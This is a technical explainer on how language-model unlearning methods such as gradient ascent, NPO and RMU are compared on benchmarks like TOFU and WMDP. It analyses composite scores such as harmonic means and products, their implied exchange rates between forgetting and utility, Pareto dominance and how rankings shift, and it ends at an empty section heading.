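# Comparing language model unlearning methods: composite scores, utility thresholds and Pareto frontiers

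## Forgetting, retained utility and why two models can be hard to rank

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove a chosen body of knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, while keeping the model's other abilities. With large language models, a private person may invoke a legal right to erasure, a publisher may object that a model reproduces its books, and a developer may want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The clean solution is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, but that costs far too much to do for every request, so researchers look for short additional training runs that come close to the same result.

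Most unlearning runs do some damage to the model's other abilities. For example, further training to make a model forget one author's biography also changes weights that its answers about other authors depend on. Researchers comparing two unlearning methods therefore measure how much of the targeted knowledge is gone and how well the model still does everything else, and then have to decide which method is better from two numbers per model.

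### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

An unlearning experiment usually starts by splitting the data into a forget set, the examples whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, the examples whose influence it should keep. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, then trained two existing language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are fictitious, the models could only have learned about them from these pairs. The forget set contains the pairs for 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total), and the remaining pairs form the retain set.

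The retrained model is trained from the start on everything except the forget set, so it shows what correct forgetting looks like. In TOFU, producing it takes little compute because only the last stage of training has to run again, on the retain set alone. The retrained model can still answer some questions about the missing authors, for example by guessing a book's genre from its title, so it earns some points on almost any test of the forget set.

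### The methods

The same fairly small group of methods appears in many comparisons. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve methods into families according to whether they push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, scramble its internal representation of that text, or train it to decline to answer. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared code library that contains every method in this table except KL-regularised ascent.

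| Method | What the training does |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (GA) | Raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting the correct answers. |
| Gradient difference (GD, also GradDiff) | Does the same while training on the retain set in the ordinary way. |
| KL-regularised ascent (KL) | Raises the loss on the forget set while holding next-word probabilities on the retain set close to the original model's; KL divergence measures how far two distributions differ. |
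| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | Treats forget-set answers as unwanted and lowers their probability relative to the original model, with a push that fades as the probability falls. |
| SimNPO | Works like NPO, but drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer. |
| Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | Drives the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and holds those on the retain set in place. |
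| UNDIAL | Lowers the score of the correct next word in the original model's output and trains the model to imitate the altered output. |
| Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) | Trains the model to prefer plausible different answers, which it generated itself, to the true ones. |
| "I don't know" variants (IdkNLL, IdkDPO) | Train the model to reply that it does not know, either by plain training on such replies (IdkNLL) or by teaching a preference for them over the true answer (IdkDPO). |

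Gradient ascent (GA) alone, as Dorna and colleagues define it, has no term for the retain set. It serves mostly as a baseline that fails, because enough gradient ascent makes a model produce gibberish on any subject.

### The two axes in practice

TOFU combines nine numbers into one measure of utility. Maini and colleagues ask the model questions from three sources at growing distance from the forget set: the fictitious authors it should remember (the retain set), real authors, and general facts about the world. For each source they compute the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one (ROUGE), and a truth ratio that compares the probabilities of false and true answers. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine, an average that one very low value drags down. When GD removed 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, ROUGE fell steeply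 on the retain set, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts, so a test of world facts alone would have found almost no damage.

Forget quality, TOFU's other axis, compares the unlearned model with the retrained model. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of five false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer, with an adjustment for length. They do this for both models and compare the two lists of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest vertical gap between the lists' cumulative distributions, which show the share of ratios below any given value. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least as wide if both lists came from the same distribution. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained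 one. For Llama-2-7B on the 10% split, the p-value before any unlearning was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Researchers apply unlearning to off-the-shelf models that picked up this knowledge in their original training, and retraining a model without it for comparison would be too expensive. Fan and colleagues describe the usual practice as measuring forgetting by accuracy on the hazardous questions, where lower is better, and utility by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With four options per question, blind guessing gives 25%, which replaces the retrained model used in TOFU as the reference point for forgetting. An accuracy of 10% would not show deeper forgetting than 25%, because a model can miss the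 right answer that reliably only if something in it still identifies that answer.

### Putting both axes on one scale

Raw scores like these cannot be summed or averaged directly. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 65% of WMDP questions and 60% of MMLU questions correctly before unlearning, and 35% and 57% afterwards. A naive conversion subtracts WMDP accuracy from 1 to get a forgetting score and uses MMLU accuracy as the utility score. The unlearned model then gets 0.65 for forgetting and 0.57 for utility, an average of 0.61. The original model gets 0.35 and 0.60, an average of about 0.48, even though it has forgotten nothing. A ruined model that guesses at every question gets 0.75 and 0.25, an average of 0.50, which ranks it above the original.

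Measuring each axis relative to both the original model and chance fixes this problem. The unlearned model lost 30 of the 40 points that separated the original from guessing, so its forgetting score is 30/40 = 0.75. It kept 57/60 = 0.95 of the original MMLU accuracy. The untouched model now correctly gets 0 for forgetting and 1 for utility, but the guessing model still keeps 25/60, or 42%, of its utility. Subtracting chance from both MMLU figures reduces the guessing model's score to 0 and the unlearned model's retained utility to 32/35, about 0.91.

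Dorna and colleagues similarly rescale scores on TOFU so that the original model scores 0.00 on forgetting and 1.00 on utility. The retrained model, which is the standard for correct forgetting, scores only 0.31 on forgetting. Rescaling sets where an axis begins, but it doesn't determine how high a forgetting score should be.

TOFU's p-value is harder to use because it measures the strength of evidence for a difference, not its size. Suppose the largest gap between the two distributions is 0.2. By the standard large-sample formula, the p-value is about 0.40 with the 40 questions of the 1% split, 0.0007 with the 200 questions of the 5% split, and 0.0000002 with the 400 questions of the 10% split. So the same distance from the retrained model can count as excellent forgetting or as none, depending on how many authors are in the forget set.

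Very low and very high p-values also cause problems. Models with p-values of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴ may lie at very different distances from the retrained model, yet both count as zero in any average with a utility of 0.6. If an unlearned model matched the retrained one, its p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the difference between one model's 0.9 and another's 0.3 could easily be luck. A high p-value can also mean only that the test had too few questions to find a difference.

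The p-value is still useful because it compares the unlearned model directly with the retrained one. A low value can be informative. In the 1% setting, no Llama-2-7B model in the main runs of Maini and colleagues got above 0.01, and with 40 questions a p-value that low requires a gap of roughly 0.36. Maini and colleagues also keep forget quality on a separate axis, where its odd scale does less harm. Dorna and colleagues leave forget quality out of their combined score.

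### One method, many models

So far each method has stood for one model. In practice a method is a recipe with settings, and most of the recipes in the table share a form that Fan and colleagues write as a single loss to minimise:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L_forget falls as the model forgets the forget set, L_retain falls as it does better on the retain set, and λ ≥ 0 sets the balance between the two terms. With λ = 0 and gradient ascent as the forget term, the formula is GA. A large λ preserves performance on the retain set but slows forgetting. A method's unlearning strength covers any setting that increases forgetting, including a smaller λ and, usually, a higher learning rate or more training steps. Each combination of settings produces a different model, whose forgetting score and retained utility together form an operating point.

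In TOFU, Maini and colleagues measured each model after every pass through the forget set and plotted how its forget quality and utility changed. Forget quality mostly rose as utility fell. On the 5% split, several runs ended with high forget quality and a model too damaged to use. But more steps do not always produce more forgetting. With GD and with training on "I don't know" replies, utility first dropped sharply and later recovered, while forget quality fell again.

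λ also does not fix the rate at which a method trades retained utility for forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* that the forget term in GD can become extremely large in a long run and overshadow the retain term. Two runs with the same λ but different lengths can therefore differ greatly in forgetting and retained utility.

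A published table usually shows one point per method. Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 tuning trials to each of eight methods; for NPO, these were combinations of three learning rates, three weights on the retain term and three values of a setting inside the forget term. Their results table has one row for NPO. They picked the settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and they warn that the selection rule can change the ranking considerably. When such a table ranks one method above another, it directly supports only a claim about the two selected models.

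### Dominance, and pairs without an order

Some pairs of models can be ranked without a formula because one model's operating point dominates the other's, meaning it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Three invented models, with both axes rescaled so that higher is better, show which pairs this rule can rank.

| Model | Forgetting score | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|
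| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A and B both dominate C, so there is no reason to choose C, whatever weight someone puts on forgetting or utility, as long as both axes measure what they should. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A forgets more and B retains more utility. A and B are therefore the non-dominated points of this set.

Real results often look like A and B. Wang and colleagues measure both forgetting and retained utility with extraction strength, which is high when the model needs only a short opening of an answer to produce the rest word for word. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, KL-regularised ascent reduced extraction strength from 0.83 to 0.03 on the forget set, but also from 0.83 to 0.27 on other data. NPO left it at 0.16 on the forget set and 0.69 on other data. As shares of the original values, KL-regularised ascent removed 96%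 and kept 33%, while NPO removed 80% and kept 84%. Most people would choose the NPO model, but neither model dominates the other, so that choice depends on a judgement about how much utility matters.

A model can also be non-dominated without being good at both forgetting and retaining utility. In the same experiment, GA scored 0.00 on the forget set and 0.00 on everything else. A model that kept some utility dominates GA only if it also scored 0.00 on the forget set. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, is non-dominated as long as unlearning reduces every other model's utility at least a little.

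Researchers can compare a pair like A and B in three ways. They can combine forgetting and retained utility into one score, as Dorna and colleagues do, but the formula then sets how much utility a point of forgetting is worth. They can bring all models to roughly the same retained utility and compare only how much of the forget set each model retains, as Wang and colleagues do, but they then have to make that trade-off when they choose the utility level. Or they can vary each method's strength and report the whole curve of forgetting against utility. This requires training many more models, and the curves of two methods may still cross.

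## Harmonic means, products and other composite scores

A composite score S turns the forgetting score f and the retained utility u of one model into a single number, and so puts a price on utility. A small gain in forgetting raises S at the rate ∂S/∂f, and a small loss of utility lowers it at the rate ∂S/∂u. The two cancel when the model gives up

exchange rate = (∂S/∂f) / (∂S/∂u)

points of utility for each point of forgetting, where a point is 0.01 on either axis. Some formulas keep this rate fixed. In others it depends on how much the model has already forgotten and how much utility it has left.

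### Averages and differences

The arithmetic mean, (f + u)/2, has an exchange rate of 1 everywhere. A weighted version underlies the Normalized Machine Unlearning Score (NoMUS), which Choi and Na (2023) proposed in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* for models trained on face images. Its forgetting half comes from a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in the training data. If the attack is right with frequency M, then

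NoMUS = λ · accuracy + (1 − λ) · (1 − 2|M − ½|)

If an attack does no better than chance, M = ½ and the model gets the maximum forgetting score. But the same happens when unlearning has ruined the model, so with λ = ½, a model with no accuracy left still scores 0.5.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's average result on the concepts it should lose from its average on the concepts it should keep. The paper's benchmark, GEMMU, is for models that take both images and text, and it covers people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. If u is the average on the concepts to keep and f is 1 minus the average on the concepts to lose, the difference equals f + u − 1, so it ranks models exactly as the arithmetic mean of f and u does.

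The difference handles an unchanged model and a model that gets everything wrong better than NoMUS does. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged about 57 on retained concepts and 61 on targeted ones across the six reported tests, a difference of −4. A model that got everything wrong would score 0. Gradient ascent (GA) ended with both averages at about 36, so it also scored 0, while the best method scored about 61.

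That best method was gradient difference (GD), and its result also shows how a plain average can hide damage, since a gain on any test can offset a loss on any other. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of retained concepts fell from 72% to 48%. The average over all six retained tests still rose from 57 to 63 because the model improved on fill-in-the-blank and written answers, probably due to the extra training on the retain set.

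Chew and colleagues use the difference first to choose each method's settings on the training examples, then to rank the methods on unseen examples. The choice of settings can reverse the ranking. With the same formula and benchmark, RMU clearly beat KL-regularised ascent when both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but lost by a wide margin when both used 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### Products of gains

The product f · u is zero whenever either factor is zero, so neither the untouched model nor a ruined one can score well, provided that f is zero for the untouched model and u is zero for the ruined one. A small gain in forgetting offsets a loss of utility u/f times as large. A model that has forgotten little and kept nearly all its utility can therefore lose several points of utility per point of forgetting gained without lowering its score, while a model that has forgotten nearly everything and kept little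 utility can lose only a fraction of a point.

The 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, described in *Are We Making Progress in Unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), scored entries with a product of three factors. Entrants had to make a model that estimates age from face photographs forget part of its training data. The organisers multiplied a forgetting score, f, by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's on retained data, and by the same ratio on test data. The entry with the highest forgetting score had poor utility, which lowered its final score. If both ratios equal r, the final score is f · r² and the exchange rate is r/(2f), half that of the simple product. An entry with both ratios at 0.8 kept 64% of its forgetting score.

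A more recent product is S-Unlearning, from Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. They measure utility by accuracy R on MMLU and first subtract chance:

R̄ = (R − 0.25) / 0.75, with negative values set to 0

They then multiply R̄ by a forgetting score Ū, which also runs from 0 to 1. When the target is dangerous knowledge, they correct Ū for chance in the same way. The product is the area of a rectangle, which is the hypervolume for a single point. The correction works as intended for models that unlearning has ruined. Of twelve models that they made to unlearn dangerous knowledge, two scored 0.00, which means that their MMLU accuracy had fallen to about the level of guessing.

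The score is too generous to models that have unlearned nothing. Before any unlearning, the models scored between 0.27 and 0.30 on dangerous knowledge and between 0.32 and 0.43 on toxic language. Suppose a model initially answers 55% of the hazardous questions and 60% of MMLU correctly. Rescaling both accuracies so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 gives 0.40 for the hazardous questions, so Ū = 0.60, and R̄ = 0.47 for MMLU. The product is 0.28. The model gets this credit for hazardous facts that it never knew. Measuring forgetting relative to the original model's accuracy, as in the earlier WMDP example, would bring the score to 0.

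Without that step, very different outcomes can receive the same score. On toxic language, Atil and colleagues' method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.34 to 0.43, which is also the score of the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B.

Dividing every model's utility by the same constant, such as the original model's accuracy, doesn't change how a product score ranks the models, because it divides every product by that constant. Subtracting chance accuracy can change the ranking, because it removes a larger share of a low accuracy than of a high one.

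### Products of losses

Multiplication goes wrong when the two factors measure failure. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, study which words in an answer gradient ascent should act on. To pick the best settings on TOFU they use

aggregate = −log₁₀(forget quality) × utility loss in per cent

where lower is better. The retrained model gets 0, because its forget quality is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The untouched model also gets 0, because it has lost no utility. For Llama-3.2-1B on the 10% split, the untouched model's forget quality is about 10⁻²¹, and it still has a perfect score.

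Koh and colleagues chose a product to penalise models that do badly on either criterion and to favour balanced ones. A product of gains tends to do that, but a product of losses does the opposite. Among pairs of losses that sum to 10, the balanced pair 5 × 5 has the worst product, 25, while 1 × 9 gives 9 and 0 × 10 gives 0.

The problem is worse when unlearning slightly improves utility, because the utility loss becomes negative and models that have forgotten less get better scores. On Llama-2-7B with the 1% split, SCN, which applies gradient ascent only to nouns, left forget quality unchanged from the original model and raised utility by 0.279%. Its aggregate of −0.808 was the best in that setting. SCE, which acts only on named entities, scored −12.099 on the 10% split, from a forgetting term of 5.672 and a utility gain of 2.133%. Doubling the forgetting term, which would mean a much worse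 match with the retrained model, would have improved the score to −24.2. Averaged over the three splits of Llama-2-7B, SCE had the best aggregate of the eight methods and the worst forgetting.

Koh and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They note that SCE's score on the 10% split comes from the rise in utility. When selecting settings, they also discard models whose utility has collapsed or whose forgetting term exceeds 12. That cut-off would exclude the untouched models on the 5% and 10% splits, where the term is between 12.2 and 27.2, but not those on the 1% split, where it is between 1.8 and 2.9. Turning each loss into a gain before multiplying would make the cut-off unnecessary.

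### What the harmonic mean rewards

The harmonic mean of f and u is

H = 2fu / (f + u)

A little algebra turns it into the arithmetic mean minus a penalty for imbalance:

H = (f + u)/2 − (f − u)² / (2(f + u))

SimNPO scores (0.32, 1.00) in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues. The arithmetic mean is 0.66 and the penalty is 0.175, so H is 0.485. The penalty is much smaller when the two values are close. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an AltPO model with 0.925 for forgetting and 0.986 for utility on its scales, which gives a penalty of 0.001. The choice between the two means therefore matters only for models whose two scores are far apart.

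The exchange rate is the ratio of the derivatives ∂H/∂f = 2u²/(f + u)² and ∂H/∂u = 2f²/(f + u)², which is u²/f². At (0.32, 1.00), a small gain in forgetting offsets a utility loss about 9.8 times as large. At GD's result in the same comparison, (0.97, 0.79), the rate is only 0.66. These rates apply to very small changes. If f rises from 0.32 to 0.33, utility can fall from 1.00 to 0.913 without lowering H.

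| Composite | Formula | Exchange rate | At (0.32, 1.00) | At (0.97, 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean or difference | (f + u)/2 or f + u − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | fu | u/f | 3.1 | 0.81 |
| Product with utility squared | fu² | u/(2f) | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Harmonic mean | 2fu/(f + u) | u²/f² | 9.8 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | the lower of f and u | all or nothing | unlimited | 0 |

The geometric mean, √(fu), ranks models as the product does and has the same exchange rate between forgetting and utility. The minimum depends only on the lower of the two scores, so raising the higher one doesn't change it.

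The harmonic mean extends to three axes as 3/(1/f + 1/p + 1/u), where p is a privacy score. The exchange rate between any two axes is still the squared ratio of their values. Dorna and colleagues compute p from four membership inference attacks, and it rises as the unlearned model gets closer to the retrained one. Kwon and colleagues report forgetting, utility and privacy scores, along with overall scores that fit the same formula. For example, their own method scores 0.963, 0.926 and 0.645, which gives the reported overall score of 0.818.

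*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also combines the three axes this way. It tests whether unlearning works better when each training step updates a whole matrix of weights together, rather than adjusting every weight separately as the usual optimiser, AdamW, does. For GD on Llama-3.2-3B with TOFU's 10% split, one of the matrix-based optimisers raised the composite from 0.38 to 0.61. Forgetting rose from 0.25 to 0.61 and privacy from 0.43 to 0.87, but utility fell from 0.63 to 0.48, against 0.67 for the untouched model. Many people would accept that trade, but neither model dominates the other, and the composite alone doesn't show that the higher-scoring one lost more than a quarter of its original utility.

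Choi and colleagues leave utility on its raw scale, which also affects how much utility a point of forgetting can offset. For the AdamW model, with forgetting at 0.25 and utility at 0.63, a point of forgetting offsets 6.4 raw points of utility. If utility were divided by the untouched model's 0.67, as in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, a point of forgetting would offset about 9.5 raw points under the same formula. The exchange rate in a harmonic mean therefore depends on how both axes are scaled.

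### Does a low value sink the score?

Dorna and colleagues defend the harmonic mean by arguing that "a high final score demands strong performance in all constituent parts". They seem to reason that a model that fails completely on either axis is useless, however well it does on the other, so a good composite should be low whenever either axis is low, as the harmonic mean is.

A composite score should not rank an untouched model or a ruined one first, so it is reasonable to penalize complete failure on one measure. Penalizing low scores in general is harder to justify. Even the retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, so a score of 0.32 is not necessarily a failure.

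The harmonic mean H has this property only in part. If m is the lower of the two values and neither exceeds 1, H can be at most 2m/(1 + m). That limit is 0.095 when m = 0.05, which is a very low score, but it is 0.485 when m = 0.32. Conversely, a score of H guarantees that both axes reach at least H/(2 − H). A score of 0.9 guarantees 0.82 on each axis, so the sentence quoted above is true of high scores, but a score of 0.5 guarantees only 0.33. With three axes, the guarantee is H/(3 − 2H). The best unlearned model in the three-axis comparison by Dorna and colleagues scored 0.53, which guarantees only 0.27 on each axis.

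In this middle range, a model with a low value on one axis often still outranks a more balanced one. For example, (0.32, 1.00) has a harmonic mean of 0.485, while an invented model at (0.45, 0.50) has a harmonic mean of 0.474, even though the invented model has the higher minimum (0.45 against 0.32). The arithmetic mean and the product give the same order. Among the formulas in the table, only the minimum reverses it, so the minimum is the right score for someone who thinks the weaker axis should decide the ranking. The invented model would tie if its utility were 0.526, so under the harmonic mean a gain of 0.13 in forgetting offsets the loss of nearly half of a model's utility.

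Even if every step of the defence were correct, it would not justify choosing the harmonic mean over the product, the geometric mean or the minimum. All four are zero when either axis is zero, but when both axes are above zero, they differ greatly in how much gain on one axis offsets a loss on the other.

The defence also depends on where the zero of each axis lies, as an example from Dorna and colleagues shows. When they introduce the defence, they are rating ways of measuring forgetting by the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. Faithfulness is the probability that a metric gives a higher value to a randomly chosen model that saw the forget set than to one that did not, with ties counting half. Robustness is how well the metric holds up when someone compresses or retrains the model. They say the harmonic mean should catch a metric that always returns the same value, which would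 be robust but entirely unfaithful.

But such a metric has a faithfulness of 0.5 because it ties on every pair, so with a robustness of 1 its harmonic mean is 0.67. Two of the twelve real metrics they tested scored lower, at 0.66 and 0.61, and a third also scored 0.67. To give the useless metric a harmonic mean of 0, they would have had to rescale faithfulness so that 0.5 became 0.

### Harmonic means inside harmonic means

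Dorna and colleagues' composite combines three scores, each of which is itself a harmonic mean. The forgetting score combines four measures of remaining knowledge, each subtracted from 1, and the privacy score combines the four attacks. The utility score combines TOFU's nine-part model utility with fluency, which a classifier measures by checking whether the model's answers about the forgotten authors are gibberish.

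Nesting harmonic means gives each number an implicit weight. Because a harmonic mean averages reciprocals, this weight depends on the number's place in the hierarchy. Each knowledge measure and each attack has a weight of 1/12. Fluency has 1/6, and the nine numbers in model utility share another 1/6, or 1/54 each. A flat harmonic mean of all 18 numbers would have given each 1/18. Before utility is rescaled to the original model, fluency therefore counts as much as everything TOFU measures about retained knowledge. That may be sensible, but it results from the grouping, not from an argument about how much fluency matters.

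A very small value can also make the other scores almost irrelevant. GD's privacy score in their comparison is about 0.003, which lowers its three-axis composite to about 0.01. Restoring its utility from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00 would add less than 0.00001 to the composite. Doubling the privacy score to about 0.007 would roughly double the composite, although the two privacy scores would be hard to tell apart in practice.

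The harmonic mean needs a special rule for scores of zero, because it uses the reciprocal of each score and 1/0 is undefined. For example, a model that reproduces every word of its training answers before unlearning gets 1 for exact memorisation, which becomes 0 after subtraction from 1. A program can return 0 for the whole mean, which is the limit as the score approaches 0, or replace the zero with a small positive number.

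The size of the floor affects the score. Suppose three of the four knowledge measures give 0.9 and the fourth gives 0. With a floor of 0.01 the forgetting score is 0.039, and with a floor of 0.001 it is 0.004. Combining these with a utility of 1.00 gives overall scores of 0.075 and 0.008. A floor this small won't turn a bad model into a good one, but it can decide the order among bad models, and a search over settings may contain many of those. If the program returns 0 instead of applying a floor, all models with a zero on any measure tie.

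### A different set of weights for every model

Hand and Christen (2018) raised a more basic objection to the harmonic mean in *A Note on Using the F-Measure for Evaluating Record Linkage Algorithms*. Record linkage is the task of finding which entries in two databases refer to the same person. Researchers often score programs for it by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of declared matches that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches that the program finds). Hand and Christen rewrote this as a weighted arithmetic mean. In the notation used here, it becomes

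H = w · f + (1 − w) · u, with w = u / (f + u)

The weights depend on the model's own results. In record linkage, a program that declares more matches gets a higher weight on its precision. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem or the person solving it, and should not vary with the program under test.

In unlearning, the formula gives forgetting a weight of 76% for the model at (0.32, 1.00) and 45% for the one at (0.97, 0.79). This difference in weights can affect how two close models rank. Suppose model X is at (0.90, 0.30) and model Y is at (0.40, 0.50). X has the higher harmonic mean, 0.450 to 0.444. But if both models are scored with X's weights, 25% on forgetting and 75% on utility, Y scores higher, 0.475 to 0.450. With Y's weights, X scores much higher than Y.

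However, H applies the same formula to every model and produces one consistent ranking, in which a dominated model never ranks above the model that dominates it. The weights appear only when H is rewritten as a weighted arithmetic mean, and their ratio, w/(1 − w) = u/f, is not the rate at which H trades utility for forgetting. That rate is u²/f², because the weights change as the model's scores change. The geometric mean can also be rewritten this way, with w = √u/(√f + √u), so the objection, taken literally, rules out every mean except one with fixed weights.

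The harmonic mean's exchange rate between utility and forgetting still needs a justification. In record linkage, one can often assign a loss to a false match and another to a missed one, and the total loss is then a sum with fixed weights. Losses can rarely be specified this clearly in unlearning. A hospital might hardly notice the first few points of lost accuracy but find the model unusable after losing twenty. That would justify an exchange rate that changes as accuracy falls, but not u²/f² in particular.

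Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021) later proposed replacing the F-measure, F, with *F\** = F/(2 − F). This is easy to interpret in record linkage, where it is the number of correct matches divided by the number of pairs that are true matches, declared matches or both. For unlearning, it is the guaranteed minimum score on each axis derived above. Since *F\** rises whenever F rises, it ranks everything exactly as F does and doesn't resolve how important each axis is relative to the other.

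A weighted average of forgetting and utility can fail to select a balanced model whatever weights the user chooses. Consider three hypothetical models with (forgetting, utility) scores of (0.90, 0.30), (0.30, 0.90) and (0.55, 0.55), none of which dominates another. With weight w on forgetting and 1 − w on utility, their averages are 0.3 + 0.6w, 0.9 − 0.6w and 0.55. The balanced model beats the first only if w is below 0.417 and the second only if w is above 0.583, so no weight selects it. The harmonic mean does select it, with 0.55 against 0.45 for each of the others, and so does the product, with 0.303 against 0.270.

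Any linear score with positive weights ranks at least one of the two lopsided models above (0.55, 0.55), because their midpoint, (0.60, 0.60), is better on both axes and a linear score never rates a midpoint above the better of its two ends. But the midpoint is not a model, and the closest anyone could come to it is to run both lopsided models and send each request to one of them at random. That would average 0.60 on both axes, but half of the questions about the forgotten material would go to a model that still remembers most of it.

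## How rankings change with the formula, the axes and the target

Dorna and colleagues published two rankings of the same eight models, and GD comes last in one and first in the other. Each model is a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that was trained on all of TOFU and then put through one unlearning method meant to remove 10% of the authors in it. The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, following the unlearning task at SemEval-2025. The second ranking, in the appendix, leaves out privacy.

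| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
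| GD | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Untouched model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two rankings cover the same models but are closer to reversed than to identical. Their rank correlation is about −0.6, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones.

### Changing the formula and changing the axes

The next table ranks the methods by five scores. The two harmonic means come from the paper, and the other three scores are calculated here from its component scores. An equals sign marks a tie at the published precision.

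| Method | Harmonic mean, three axes | Arithmetic mean, three axes | Lowest of the three | Harmonic mean, no privacy | Arithmetic mean, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| RMU | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| UNDIAL | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| AltPO | 4= | 3 | 5= | 2 | 2 |
| IdkNLL | 4= | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| NPO | 4= | 5= | 5= | 4 | 3= |
| IdkDPO | 7 | 5= | 5= | 3 | 3= |
| GD | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

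When the composite score leaves out privacy, the choice of formula has little effect on the ranking. Replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic mean swaps RMU and SimNPO, ties NPO with IdkDPO and changes nothing else. When privacy is included, the formula matters a great deal, because four of the eight methods have privacy scores of 0.06 or less and the formulas differ greatly in how heavily they penalize such low scores. GD's arithmetic mean is 0.59, second only to SimNPO's 0.65, but its harmonic mean is close to zero. SimNPO ranks first under both means, but ranking methods by their lowest score puts RMU first, with 0.47 to SimNPO's 0.32.

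Dominance shows which parts of these rankings don't depend on the formula. On forgetting and utility alone, GD, AltPO, NPO and SimNPO are undominated, and dominance settles 14 of the 28 pairs. Adding privacy makes the comparison more complete, but it also brings RMU into the undominated group and leaves only three settled pairs: SimNPO beats UNDIAL and IdkNLL, and AltPO beats IdkDPO, at least to two decimals. For each of the other 25 pairs, the order depends on which reasonable-looking formula is used.

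Average ranks avoid the problem of scale because they use only the order of the methods on each axis, but the order of two methods can then depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Fan and colleagues, for example, rank twelve methods on WMDP by four measures (forgetting and utility, each tested with both multiple-choice and open questions) and average the four ranks.

In the scores from Dorna and colleagues, GD ranks first on forgetting and sixth on utility, and SimNPO has the opposite ranks, so they tie. Removing RMU from the comparison moves SimNPO up to fifth on forgetting and puts it ahead of GD. Removing IdkNLL instead moves GD up to fifth on utility and puts it ahead of SimNPO. Neither RMU nor IdkNLL is a serious contender on these two axes, and removing them doesn't change the scores of GD or SimNPO.

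Rankings also depend on which test is used within an axis. Fan and colleagues found that methods that train a model to decline to answer did worse than the others when forgetting was measured by multiple-choice accuracy. This is unsurprising, because a model can learn to decline in conversation and still favour the right letter among four options. A comparison that used only multiple-choice questions would therefore rank these methods lower.

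### Tuning on one score and ranking on another

Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, the score used for the second ranking. The first ranking also includes privacy, which the selection score left out. GD's near-zero privacy score comes from a model chosen for how much it forgot, and a milder GD run from the same search might have scored much better with all three axes included.

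SimNPO's lead has a similar explanation. Its tuning had the same aim, but the best setting in the search reached only 0.49. The selected model therefore stayed close to the retrained model's level of forgetting, which helps its privacy score. SimNPO's lead in the first ranking is partly a result of its tuning falling short of the intended level of forgetting.

Leaving privacy out of the tuning makes sense because the privacy scores need a retrained model for comparison, and a developer who had one wouldn't need unlearning. The first ranking therefore shows how private a model is when its developer tunes it without being able to measure privacy. It doesn't show which method would rank first if each were tuned for all three axes. The searches were also slightly unequal. The stated allowance was 27 trials per method, but the listed settings give 20 combinations for GD and IdkNLL, 24 for SimNPO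 and 27 for the rest.

### Forgetting more than the retrained model

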